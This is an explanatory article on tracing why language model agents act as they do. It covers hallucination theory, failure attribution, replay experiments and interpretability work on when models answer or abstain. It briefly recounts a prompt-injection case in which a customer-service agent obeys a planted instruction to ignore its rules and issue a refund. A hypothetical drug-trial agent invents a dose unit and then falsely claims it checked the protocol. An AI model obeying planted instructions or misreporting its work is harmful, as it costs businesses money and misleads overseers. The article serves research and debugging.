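# Tracing the causes of what language model agents do

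## What it means to trace an agent's action to its cause

A language model agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a large language model (a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it) and acting on what the model writes. People use agents to fix software, handle customer requests, search the web and analyse data. An agent runs code, edits files and sends requests to other programs, while a chatbot only returns an answer. An agent's mistakes can therefore have consequences before anyone reads about them.

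Tracing an agent's action to its cause means finding out what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently. Developers want to know this when an agent does something wrong or unexpected. They usually have a long written record, much of it in ordinary English, which includes stated reasons. But some statements in the record may be false, and the stated reasons may have had little to do with the action, so reading the record is often not enough to find the cause.

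### The loop and its log

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and feeds the results back. A tool is any outside program, such as a search engine or a database. The model has no memory of its own, so its output depends only on its current input, which includes information from earlier steps only if the harness puts it there.

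The usual pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which interleaved reasoning with action. The model writes some reasoning, then an action, and the harness appends the result to the text that the model reads next. That cycle is one *step*, and the series of steps that makes up a complete attempt at a task is a *run* (papers also say "trajectory"). Written reasoning changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no result, so it can only affect what the model writes afterwards. The advantage of this pattern, as *SemaClaw* (2026) points out, is that a result that contradicts the agent's expectation can redirect its next thought without anyone stepping in. But the model's mistakes also stay in the text, where they can also mislead its later reasoning.

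The *history* is everything from earlier in the run that the model can read when it chooses its next action. It differs from the *log*, which is the stored record of the run that an investigator reads afterwards.

In a hypothetical run, a user asks an agent to use the files from a drug trial to estimate how much the drug lowers blood pressure.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
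| 1 | Lists the files | A data file, a data dictionary, a trial protocol |
| 2 | Opens the data file | A column headed "dose", with values 50, 100 and 200 and no unit |
| 3 | Writes "Doses are in milligrams" and renames the column "dose_mg" | A saved copy with the new heading |
| 4–5 | Drops incomplete records, adds the blood pressure readings | A clean table |
| 6 | Fits a regression | A fall of 4 points per 100 units of "dose_mg" |
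| 7–8 | Looks for outliers, draws a chart | Nothing unusual |
| 9 | Reports a fall of 4 points per 100 milligrams, and explains that the protocol gives doses in milligrams | |

The data dictionary, which the agent never opened, lists the doses in micrograms. The report gives them in milligrams, which makes the drug look a thousand times weaker than it is. The agent never opened the protocol either.

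A log of this run would hold the tool calls and their results word for word. Whether it would also hold the reasoning at step 3 depends on who made the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its developer documentation (Anthropic's *Thinking*) that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. Both come with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the harness sends that copy back with the next request, Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning into the history, so the model receives text that the investigator cannot read. Some Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching, and in the summarised setting nothing distinguishes these notes from summarised reasoning.

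OpenAI similarly does not expose its models' raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models*. Models with downloadable parameters are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how software that runs gpt-oss, the company's open model, can return the full reasoning.

Models also differ in which earlier reasoning stays in the history. Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn of a conversation, while its older ones drop it whenever the user sends a new message. If the user in the drug-trial run had interrupted with a question after step 5, an older model's history would have lost the reasoning from step 3 but kept the column heading, and that reasoning could no longer have directly influenced step 6.

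A log also doesn't show how much chance affected the agent's actions. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes the action at step *k* as a draw, *a*ₖ ~ π(· | *s*ₖ), where *s*ₖ is everything the model bases its decision on (its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history) and π is the probabilities it assigns to possible actions. An ordinary log records the draw but not the probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "milligrams" had, say, a 98 per cent or a 40 per cent chance at step 3.

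A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's output. Even at a temperature of zero, some randomness remains, at least in models that run on a company's shared servers. Shah explains that computer arithmetic rounds differently depending on the order of the additions, and that this order can change with the number of requests the server handles together. Anthropic's recent models also reject any temperature but the default. In Shah's tests, a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. For most commercial agents, though, an action is partly due to chance, and it is impossible to tell from a single log how large that part is.

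### Three places where a cause can lie

Suppose a reviewer asks why step 9 gives the dose in milligrams. She could look in the history, where the model read tables returned at steps 5 and 6 that had a column headed "dose_mg". She could look in the *reasoning text*, which a model writes before it answers or acts (papers call it "chain of thought"). There the model wrote that the protocol gives milligrams, and that sentence may have influenced the words after it. Or she could look at the computation, the arithmetic inside the model that turns the text it has read into probabilities for the next token. Perhaps most dose columns in the training data were in milligrams, and the model learned to use that unit. Researchers who study this computation often look for a *circuit*, a small set of the model's components that interventions have shown to produce a given behaviour.

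These answers are compatible, because text affects the action only through the computation, and reasoning text from one step can become history at the next. Still, an explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another. "Step 9 gives milligrams because of the column heading" may be right about the history, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "milligrams" at step 3, when there was no such heading to read. The agent's own explanation, that it followed the protocol, is wrong about the history, because the agent never opened the protocol. It could still be partly right about the text, because writing the sentence about the protocol may have made the model more likely to attach "milligrams" to its headline figure.

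The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some piece of information off the model's internal activity, and finds that at step 3 the activity distinguished microgram doses from milligram doses. This wouldn't establish that the model had the right unit and ignored or concealed it, because the presence of information doesn't show that the model used it for anything. Van Duijn and colleagues call this limitation the causal gap. They sort evidence about models into what a model does, what its activity encodes, and whether the encoded information has a causal role in the behaviour. Their table of studies on capacities such as world models and self-knowledge lists no causal evidence about agents at work. They say such evidence is scarce in general partly because it requires access to the model's parameters, which restricts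 most of the research to small models and narrow tasks. Most claims about the computation behind an agent's action are therefore extrapolated from models answering isolated questions.

### Ways for a record to be false

A *hallucination* is a statement that the model presents as fact without support in its input, its tool results or the world. An example is "Doses are in milligrams" at step 3. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, uses a similar definition: output that looks credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context provided. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly for erroneous operations at any stage of an agent's work, including a badly ordered plan. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing because an investigator can check a statement against the data dictionary. Its drawback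 is that if the doses had really been in milligrams, the model might have produced the same sentence in the same way, and nobody would have called it a hallucination or looked for its cause.

*Unfaithful reasoning* is reasoning text that does not reflect what produced the answer or action. The appeal to the protocol at step 9 is an example, if the column heading caused the action. Unfaithful reasoning can be factually correct. Even if the protocol does mention milligrams, the reasoning would be unfaithful because the agent never read the protocol.

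The remaining two terms concern results. *Fabrication* means reporting a result that no step produced. For example, the agent says the effect held up after it excluded the oldest patients, but it never ran that analysis. *Misattribution* means reporting a real result as if it came from a different experiment, measure or run, as when the agent presents the fall in blood pressure at 12 weeks as the figure for 24 weeks. Misattribution is probably harder to catch, because a search of the log will find the misattributed number and seem to confirm it, whereas a search for a fabricated result finds nothing. Checking the claim's *provenance*, the recorded chain from a claim back to the data, code and run that produced it, would expose the error. In the drug-trial run, the number 4 can be traced through the regression at step 6 to the original file, but its unit has no recorded source.

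False statements matter to tracing in two different ways. The one at step 3 is a cause of what the agent does later, because the model reads it, or the heading that came from it, at every following step and bases its later work on it. Lin and colleagues describe hallucinations of this sort as spreading and accumulating over many steps, whereas earlier research on language models dealt mostly with errors confined to a single step. The renamed column makes the problem worse, because when the regression tool returns a table with the heading "dose_mg", the model's own guess comes back as a tool result and from then on looks like outside evidence.

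The statement at step 9 about the protocol is a false account of a cause. It came too late to have produced the error, and deleting it would not correct the figure. It misleads the investigator, who looks for a mistake in the protocol or concludes that the agent checked the unit against a source that happened to be wrong. A false account of one action can also cause a later one. If the user asks a follow-up question, the model will read its own justification as a record of what happened, and may well assure the user that it has verified the units.

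*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying the step, or the agent where several work together, that is responsible for a failed run. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah calls blaming the step that issued the refund "a category error", since that call follows mechanically from the decision before it. Similarly, in the drug-trial run, the wrong figure appears at step 9 and takes shape at step 6, but the mistake occurs at step 3. *AgentHallu* (2026) frames the task as finding the step where the initial hallucination originates. Many other researchers look for the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Both searches plausibly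 end at step 3 in the drug-trial run, but they can identify different steps in other runs, because an agent's first false statement may be harmless, and the step that ruins a run may be a poor choice of tool that contains no false statement.

### Going together, changing, and what would have happened

Whether a step was decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been different, and a log alone cannot establish that. A collection of logs can show *association*, meaning that two things tend to occur together. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the logs of an airline customer-service agent on 50 tasks for six kinds of fault, without seeing whether each run had succeeded. Runs with a tool-use fault succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for runs without one. This association does not show that tool-use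 faults help the agent succeed. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flagged runs may have involved more complex tool use, and with roughly 20 flagged runs against 30 others, the gap could also be due to chance.

The same data contain a more believable pattern. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs where it lost track of the state of the task, against 73.5 per cent of other runs. According to the abstract, this fault "reduces success probability by 49%", which is a relative figure. The comparison does not show that the fault caused the whole reduction, because a confusing task might make the agent both lose track and fail. In that case, fixing the fault would improve the success rate by less than the figure suggests.

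An *intervention* gets around this by deliberately changing one thing and observing the effect. The natural way to do this with an agent is *replay*, which means restoring an earlier point of the run and letting the agent continue from there. An investigator could restore the drug-trial run to step 3, replace "milligrams" with "micrograms" in both the sentence and the heading, and see what step 9 reports. Because the model samples its words at random, one continuation is weak evidence, and even many need a baseline. *ReplayRCA* (2026) provides one by also replaying the agent's original action from the same point, with fresh continuations. Suppose 8 of 10 edited continuations report the right effect, but so do 3 of 10 unedited ones, because the agent sometimes opens the data dictionary later on. The edit then accounts for about 5 successes in 10, though without the baseline it would seem to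 account for all 8.

An investigator can intervene in any of the three places by editing the history, overwriting part of the model's internal activity, or changing the reasoning text. *Project Ariadne* (2026) changes the reasoning text by replacing a written thought with one that contradicts it. Outsiders have less freedom with commercial models, however. Anthropic requires developers to return the latest reasoning unmodified, and on its newest models, changing an earlier message can make the request fail if reasoning follows that message.

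A narrower, *counterfactual* question is whether the run that failed would have succeeded if step 3 had been different and everything else, including the random draws, had stayed the same. Replaying the run with fresh draws shows what tends to happen, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing a repair. Someone assigning blame for a particular incident needs to know how that one run would have gone, which nobody can observe directly. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) comes closer by estimating what an agent would have reported if the user had worded the request differently, with a sampling method that keeps the alternative text close in meaning to the original when the change in wording is small. The two questions have nearly the same answer when nearly every continuation ends the same way. When the continuations split evenly, an investigator may establish that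 step 3 matters a good deal and still not know whether correcting it would have saved this run.

Some researchers study these problems with mathematical theory. Others experiment on a model's internal workings, its written reasoning, the text it has read, or whole runs restarted from a chosen step. Still others annotate logs and incident reports, audit research that agents have done, interview scientists and try out traceable records, or study what happens when agents replace people in experiments.

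## Mathematical theory of why models make false statements

The agent in the drug-trial run wrote "Doses are in milligrams" without having read a unit anywhere. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation of why a model would write such a sentence instead of admitting that it didn't know. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

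The argument has one part for each of the two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In *post-training*, its developer adjusts it to be more useful, partly by rewarding good answers.

### From judging sentences to writing them

The first part starts from the idea that writing valid sentences is at least as hard as recognising them. All the plausible sentences of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, are divided into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The training text is assumed, generously, to contain only valid sentences. The test is to tell valid sentences from errors in a mix where half come from the training text and half are picked at random from E.

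Any language model can take this test. It counts a sentence as valid if it gives the sentence a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let *m* be the share of the test that it gets wrong, and let err be the probability that the same model produces an error when it writes. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

The model can fail the test in two ways. If it accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid sentence, it gives too little probability to something in the training text, and the missing probability must go to other sentences. The two correction terms account for the probability that could shift without producing errors, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid sentences and errors each make up half the test.

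The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. For a true-or-false question the ratio is at least 1, which makes this bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

The second correction, δ, measures *calibration*. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the sentences it accepts and the share of the training text those sentences make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted sentences too much total probability, scaling down their probabilities would improve its imitation of the text, so training should already have done that. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less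 so after post-training.

The bound therefore doesn't prove that every model must make false statements. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes none. If the training text gives the date nine times in ten, that model has a δ of 0.9, and the bound doesn't imply any errors. A model has to make some answers up if it answers about as often as the people who wrote its training text but knows less than they did.

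### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are hard to classify because they follow no pattern, so a model that has never read someone's birthday can't work it out. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

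err ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Suppose the training text has 100 million examples about birthdays, and a fifth of them concern a person whose birthday comes up only once. Then *s* is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18 per cent of such questions wrong, provided people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. With one million examples the floor drops to about 8 per cent. With 10,000 the third term is 0.9, which puts the bound below zero, so it sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues' summary, that a fifth of birthdays appearing once means errors on at least 20 per cent, leaves out these corrections. They also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the floor, or roughly 20 per cent with 100 million examples.

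The expected errors are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The model may have memorised every birthday that appeared once, but the number of such birthdays indicates how many others never appeared. In the same way, a naturalist who keeps finding single specimens of new species can infer that many species remain unseen.

An earlier version of this result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not include questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version also has no notion of truth apart from the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true, so an agent that made a real discovery would count as hallucinating. The 2025 version avoids this problem by defining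 errors as plausible falsehoods, though somebody still has to decide which sentences are false.

Missing facts are only one cause of error. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor fit for the task. The other causes they list include mistakes copied from the training text, questions unlike anything in that text, and problems too hard for any computer to solve.

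### Why post-training leaves errors in place

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's repair to a piece of software passes a set of checks.

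They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points for answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at *t* = 0.75 it costs 3. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, but a cost of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

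| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, *t* = 0.5 | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Since abstaining always scores 0, a model that is 60 per cent sure should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the third. Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be explicit and that the main benchmarks should adopt it, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh many others that reward guessing. In a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2026) calls these tests with explicit penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

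The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it only shows which behaviour gets the highest score. It doesn't show that developers train their models towards those scores, or that a new rubric would reduce false statements by any particular amount. Vempala described the work in another talk as "entirely theoretical". GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training fits the account, but other features of post-training could also have caused it.

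### An impossibility theorem

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the right answers, and proves that no model can avoid them all. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that doesn't hallucinate, by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions with answers, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are probably compatible, because "I don't know" would seem to count as a hallucination under Xu and colleagues' definition whenever a right answer exists.

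Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, takes a different approach and models the writing of an answer as an auction. The bidders are components of the model, such as attention heads, which pass information from earlier words to later ones. Each component holds some knowledge, gains when the answer fits that knowledge, and pays or receives a charge for its influence. Karpowicz asks for four properties:

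- Each component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the others do.
- The charges add up to zero, which he calls conservation of information.
- No component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

An early version of the paper claimed that no model could have all four on any question that requires combining knowledge. The revised version is much more limited and claims "nothing unconditional about every LLM or every query". It assumes that the components' knowledge is independent, that the value they place on answers varies smoothly with what they know, and that the knowledge is *contested*. In his main example, every component holds some of the same relevant facts, so nobody can divide the credit for the answer cleanly among them. Contested knowledge also requires that no single available answer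 state all of the relevant truth.

The proof rests on a result from auction theory. Honesty and the best answer together fix the charges, apart from one free term for each component, which can't depend on that component's own report. For the charges to cancel, the free terms must add up to the total credit owed, Ω. With two components that can each reveal or withhold a fact, consider

Ω(both reveal) − Ω(only the first) − Ω(only the second) + Ω(neither)

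Any term that ignores one component's report drops out of this sum. "Contested" means that the sum isn't zero. In that case, no choice of free terms can equal Ω, and the charges don't balance.

The theorem rules out a balanced set of internal accounts, but it does not prove that the model will write something false. Karpowicz gives the example of a tiny model that correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox". He sets up a related account for it, with a different rule for the charges, and that account is also out of balance even though the answer is right. He warns that the size of the imbalance does not measure whether the evidence supports an answer.

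A model that may abstain can avoid a false statement by saying it doesn't know. In another example, a model knows that two countries held talks and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. Karpowicz objects that "I don't have information about the outcome" wastes relevant knowledge. But the model could also say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the result. He concedes that this answer is truthful and uses what the model knows, and objects only that readers may prefer a more decisive story. That preference concerns readers and training incentives, much like the grading problem, and doesn't follow from the theorem. When a model is free to write any sentence, it can usually answer a short factual question with the whole relevant truth if it knows it, so the knowledge is not contested and the theorem doesn't apply.

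When a model looks things up, a checker can compare its answer with the evidence it found. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, a program can decide whether an answer follows from a given body of evidence without knowing whether the answer is true. A model that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital fails this check if its documents don't mention the capital, while one that repeats a document's mistake about the boiling point of water passes. In the drug-trial run, "milligrams" would pass at step 9 if the checker accepted the renamed column as evidence. It is harder to build a program that checks whether an answer is true. Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether an algorithm can learn to detect hallucinations. As Karpowicz summarises their result, it can't if it sees only correct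 examples, but it can if experts also supply labelled errors.

Karpowicz also answers the objection that better engineering will eventually solve the problem. In the early version, he replied that no architecture could avoid it, which is hard to defend now that the theorem has conditions that an architecture might not meet. He grants that there is merit in the view that errors need only be rare enough.

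### What changes when a model has tools

The bound from facts seen once assumes that the training text is the only source of a fact, but the agent in the drug-trial run could have opened the data dictionary. Looking up the answer is a third option under the scoring rule, besides guessing and abstaining. Suppose the agent is 60 per cent sure of milligrams and would be 95 per cent sure of the unit after looking. With no penalty for errors, looking raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.95. At *t* = 0.75, its best option without looking is to abstain and score 0, while looking raises its expected score to 0.8. The penalty more than doubles the gain from looking, which could matter when a search takes time or money. Kalai and colleagues note that search alone doesn't solve the problem, because the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

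Their framework also assumes that the prompt determines which responses are errors, and they acknowledge that this fails when the truth depends on something outside the prompt. The unlabelled dose column could have come from a trial that used milligrams or one that used micrograms, so the text alone didn't determine whether the sentence at step 3 was false. They also assume that the model gets the same mix of prompts in use as in training. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. It probably fails for an agent, because the agent's history is full of new tool results and its own earlier mistakes.

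Length also affects the error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood. If each step of a nine-step run independently had a 2 per cent chance of containing a false statement, about 17 per cent of runs would contain at least one. But the steps aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier statements, and neither line of theory describes how one falsehood leads to the next.

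Theory of this kind predicts how often a model will err over many prompts and which habits its training rewards, but it can't identify what produced the sentence at step 3. The model may have learned in post-training to guess when it lacked information, milligrams may have been the most common unit in its training text, or the model may have copied a common mistake about doses of this size. These explanations all predict the same words, but each suggests a different fix. To choose between them, an investigator has to intervene on the model or the run, for instance on the components that determine whether the model answers or abstains. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies these components.

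## Experiments on the model's internal workings

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, usually a few dozen, then updates these lists one layer at a time. Researchers call the running list at each token the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so the final list is the sum of the initial list and every layer's result.

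Each layer contains *attention heads* and an *MLP layer* (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the drug-trial run, they could bring "mg" from the column heading to the point where the model is about to write a unit. The MLP layer processes each token separately and seems to be responsible for much of the model's recall of facts. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final token into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

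### Reading activity and changing it

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activity, but not whether the model uses it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this causal gap. Researchers choose what a probe tests for, and the model's later layers may respond to something else.

Researchers test which internal activity the model uses by changing it. They can set a component's output to zero (*ablation*), replace its activity with activity recorded on a different input (*activation patching*), or add a chosen pattern to the residual stream (*steering*). If adding a "microgram" pattern makes the model write "micrograms" at step 9, and a random pattern of the same strength doesn't, then the model's choice of unit responds to that pattern. An intervention that changes nothing gives weaker evidence, because the model may hold the same information in several places. A very strong intervention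 can mislead, because it may force the activity into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

### Familiar names

An influential explanation of why models answer when they should abstain involves whether they recognise a name. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's open Gemma models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into many *features*, each ideally tied to one recognisable concept. Some features were active when the model read a name it could recall facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Steering with these features could make the model decline questions about well-known names or invent details about unknown ones.

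*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when it is asked a question. If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress them and the model answers. For example, the model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

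The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. Something similar may have happened at step 3 of the drug-trial run, since "dose" is a familiar heading, but these experiments tested names, not units.

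### Answering against abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examines more generally which components determine whether a model answers or abstains. The experiments use ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ includes questions that have no definite answer. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing. MuSiQue is the most similar to step 3, where the document that gave the unit wasn't in the agent's history.

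The researchers measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens. The *commit-abstain margin* compares the highest logit in each group:

Δ = *z*(top answering token) − *z*(top abstaining token)

A margin of zero or more means the model favours answering. This reading of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6 per cent of cases.

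For a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81 per cent of the time (average AUROC 0.811, where 0.5 is chance). The models' activity therefore carried information about which questions they could answer. They still favoured answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

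Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too:

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

Each *v* is the contribution of one attention head or MLP layer. A positive contribution pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. κ contains a few remaining terms. The breakdown requires the researchers to hold the final rescaling of the residual stream constant, which is common practice.

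In the paper's opening example, Qwen 3.5 4B receives an unanswerable KUQ question. Components in the late layers push towards abstaining, but the margin still ends at +3.25, which makes the top answering token about 26 times (*e*^3.25) as probable as the top abstaining token. The late components would have to lower the margin by more than another 3.25 points to reverse the preference.

The paper gives a full breakdown for another case. Llama 3.2 3B had to say whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model said yes, but the dataset classes the question as an open research problem with no established answer.

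| Source | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| MLP in layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Other circuit components that favoured answering | +4.35 |
| MLP in layer 21 | −2.29 |
| MLP in layer 27 | −2.73 |
| Other circuit components that favoured abstaining | −3.07 |
| Everything outside the circuit | +3.41 |
| Total | +7.94 |

One MLP layer contributes more than the entire margin, so subtracting its contribution would leave a margin of −0.33, a slight preference for abstaining. Switching the layer off could give a different result, because it would also change the input to every later layer.

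### Finding the circuit

To find the components that mattered, the researchers gave each attention head and MLP layer a gate that multiplies its output by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They kept the model's own parameters fixed and adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued from those settings twice, once with a constant pressure to open the gates and once with a constant pressure to close them. If a component makes no difference, its gate follows the pressure. The researchers call a component *commitment-promoting* if its gate stayed open against the pressure to close, and *abstention-promoting* if its gate stayed closed against the pressure to open.

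These two groups make up the circuit, which contained between 2.0 and 11.8 per cent of each model's components, with a median of 5.2 per cent. About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP layers. Commitment-promoting components were more common in the earlier layers. Over roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, the running total of contributions rose in favour of answering, even when the model eventually abstained. The total then fell sharply when the model rightly abstained. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90 per cent of the way through the layers before falling. The researchers conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the corrective signals come late and are too weak.

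Their interventions only partly support this. Removing the abstention-promoting components had roughly the expected effect, flipping 17.1 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent the other way. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more, flipping 31.7 per cent of decisions to answering and only 3.4 per cent to abstaining. The researchers call this counterintuitive and explain that these components maintain the distinction between the two kinds of question. Removing them lowered the average AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components.

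The gating procedure may also have put some useful abstention signals in the "commitment-promoting" group, which would be a further explanation. The procedure tends to keep a gate open if the component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that does nothing on answerable questions and pushes towards abstaining on unanswerable ones also meets this condition.

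Stronger corrective signals also seem unlikely to solve the problem, because the models already declined many questions they could have answered. When the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting components by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent in the test data, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. The amplification mostly made the models more cautious, without making them much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Even multiplying the components' output by 1,000 didn't eliminate the wrong answers, though we may learn little about ordinary behaviour from activity that extreme.

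A small classifier that read the contributions separately was more accurate than the models themselves (81.4 against 69.2 per cent) and wrongly abstained less often (12.7 against 32.0 per cent). A classifier that read the same number of random components outside the circuit averaged 69.4 per cent accuracy. The circuit therefore contains useful information that disappears when the model adds the contributions together. But the classifier is a kind of probe, trained on labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the model could use the same information.

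The case studies also raise doubts about what counts as an error. Ministral 3B read that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and was then asked "many of whose key figures returned". It replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The dataset treats the question as unanswerable, so the reply counts as a failure to abstain, although it arguably corrects the false premise. The circuit also explains this case poorly. Its components together contributed −5.22 to the margin, clearly favouring abstention, but the rest of the model contributed about +6.6, leaving the margin just above zero.

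The margin would also misclassify an agent's tool calls, because it counts every token that doesn't begin an abstention as answering. If the agent had responded to the unlabelled dose column by opening the data dictionary, the margin would have grouped this sensible step with guesses. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the wrong birthdays in the theory of why training rewards guessing.

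### Misleading associations

A circuit for abstaining might explain why the model wrote a unit at step 3 when it didn't know one, but not why it wrote "milligrams" in particular. To explain why a model produces a particular word, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* that words which often occur together in the training text can draw the model's activity towards a familiar meaning that doesn't fit the context. In one example given to Qwen3-0.6B, the word "river" makes clear that "bank" means a riverbank. Words about rivers are stronger in the early layers, but words about finance take over in later layers and the model gives a financial answer.

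Their method converts the residual stream into vocabulary scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last, and keeps the highest-scoring words. It then estimates how these words depend on the prompt. For each word *v*, it finds the prompt token whose activity most favours *v*, replaces that token with an unrelated one, and measures the drop in the probability of another word *w*:

Ω(*v* → *w*) = *P*(*w* | original prompt) − *P*(*w* | altered prompt)

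A large drop means that the evidence for *v* also supported *w*. Linking the words with large drops gives a map of the associations that led to the answer. Because the replacement changes the prompt, the map does not show how the model's components passed information to one another.

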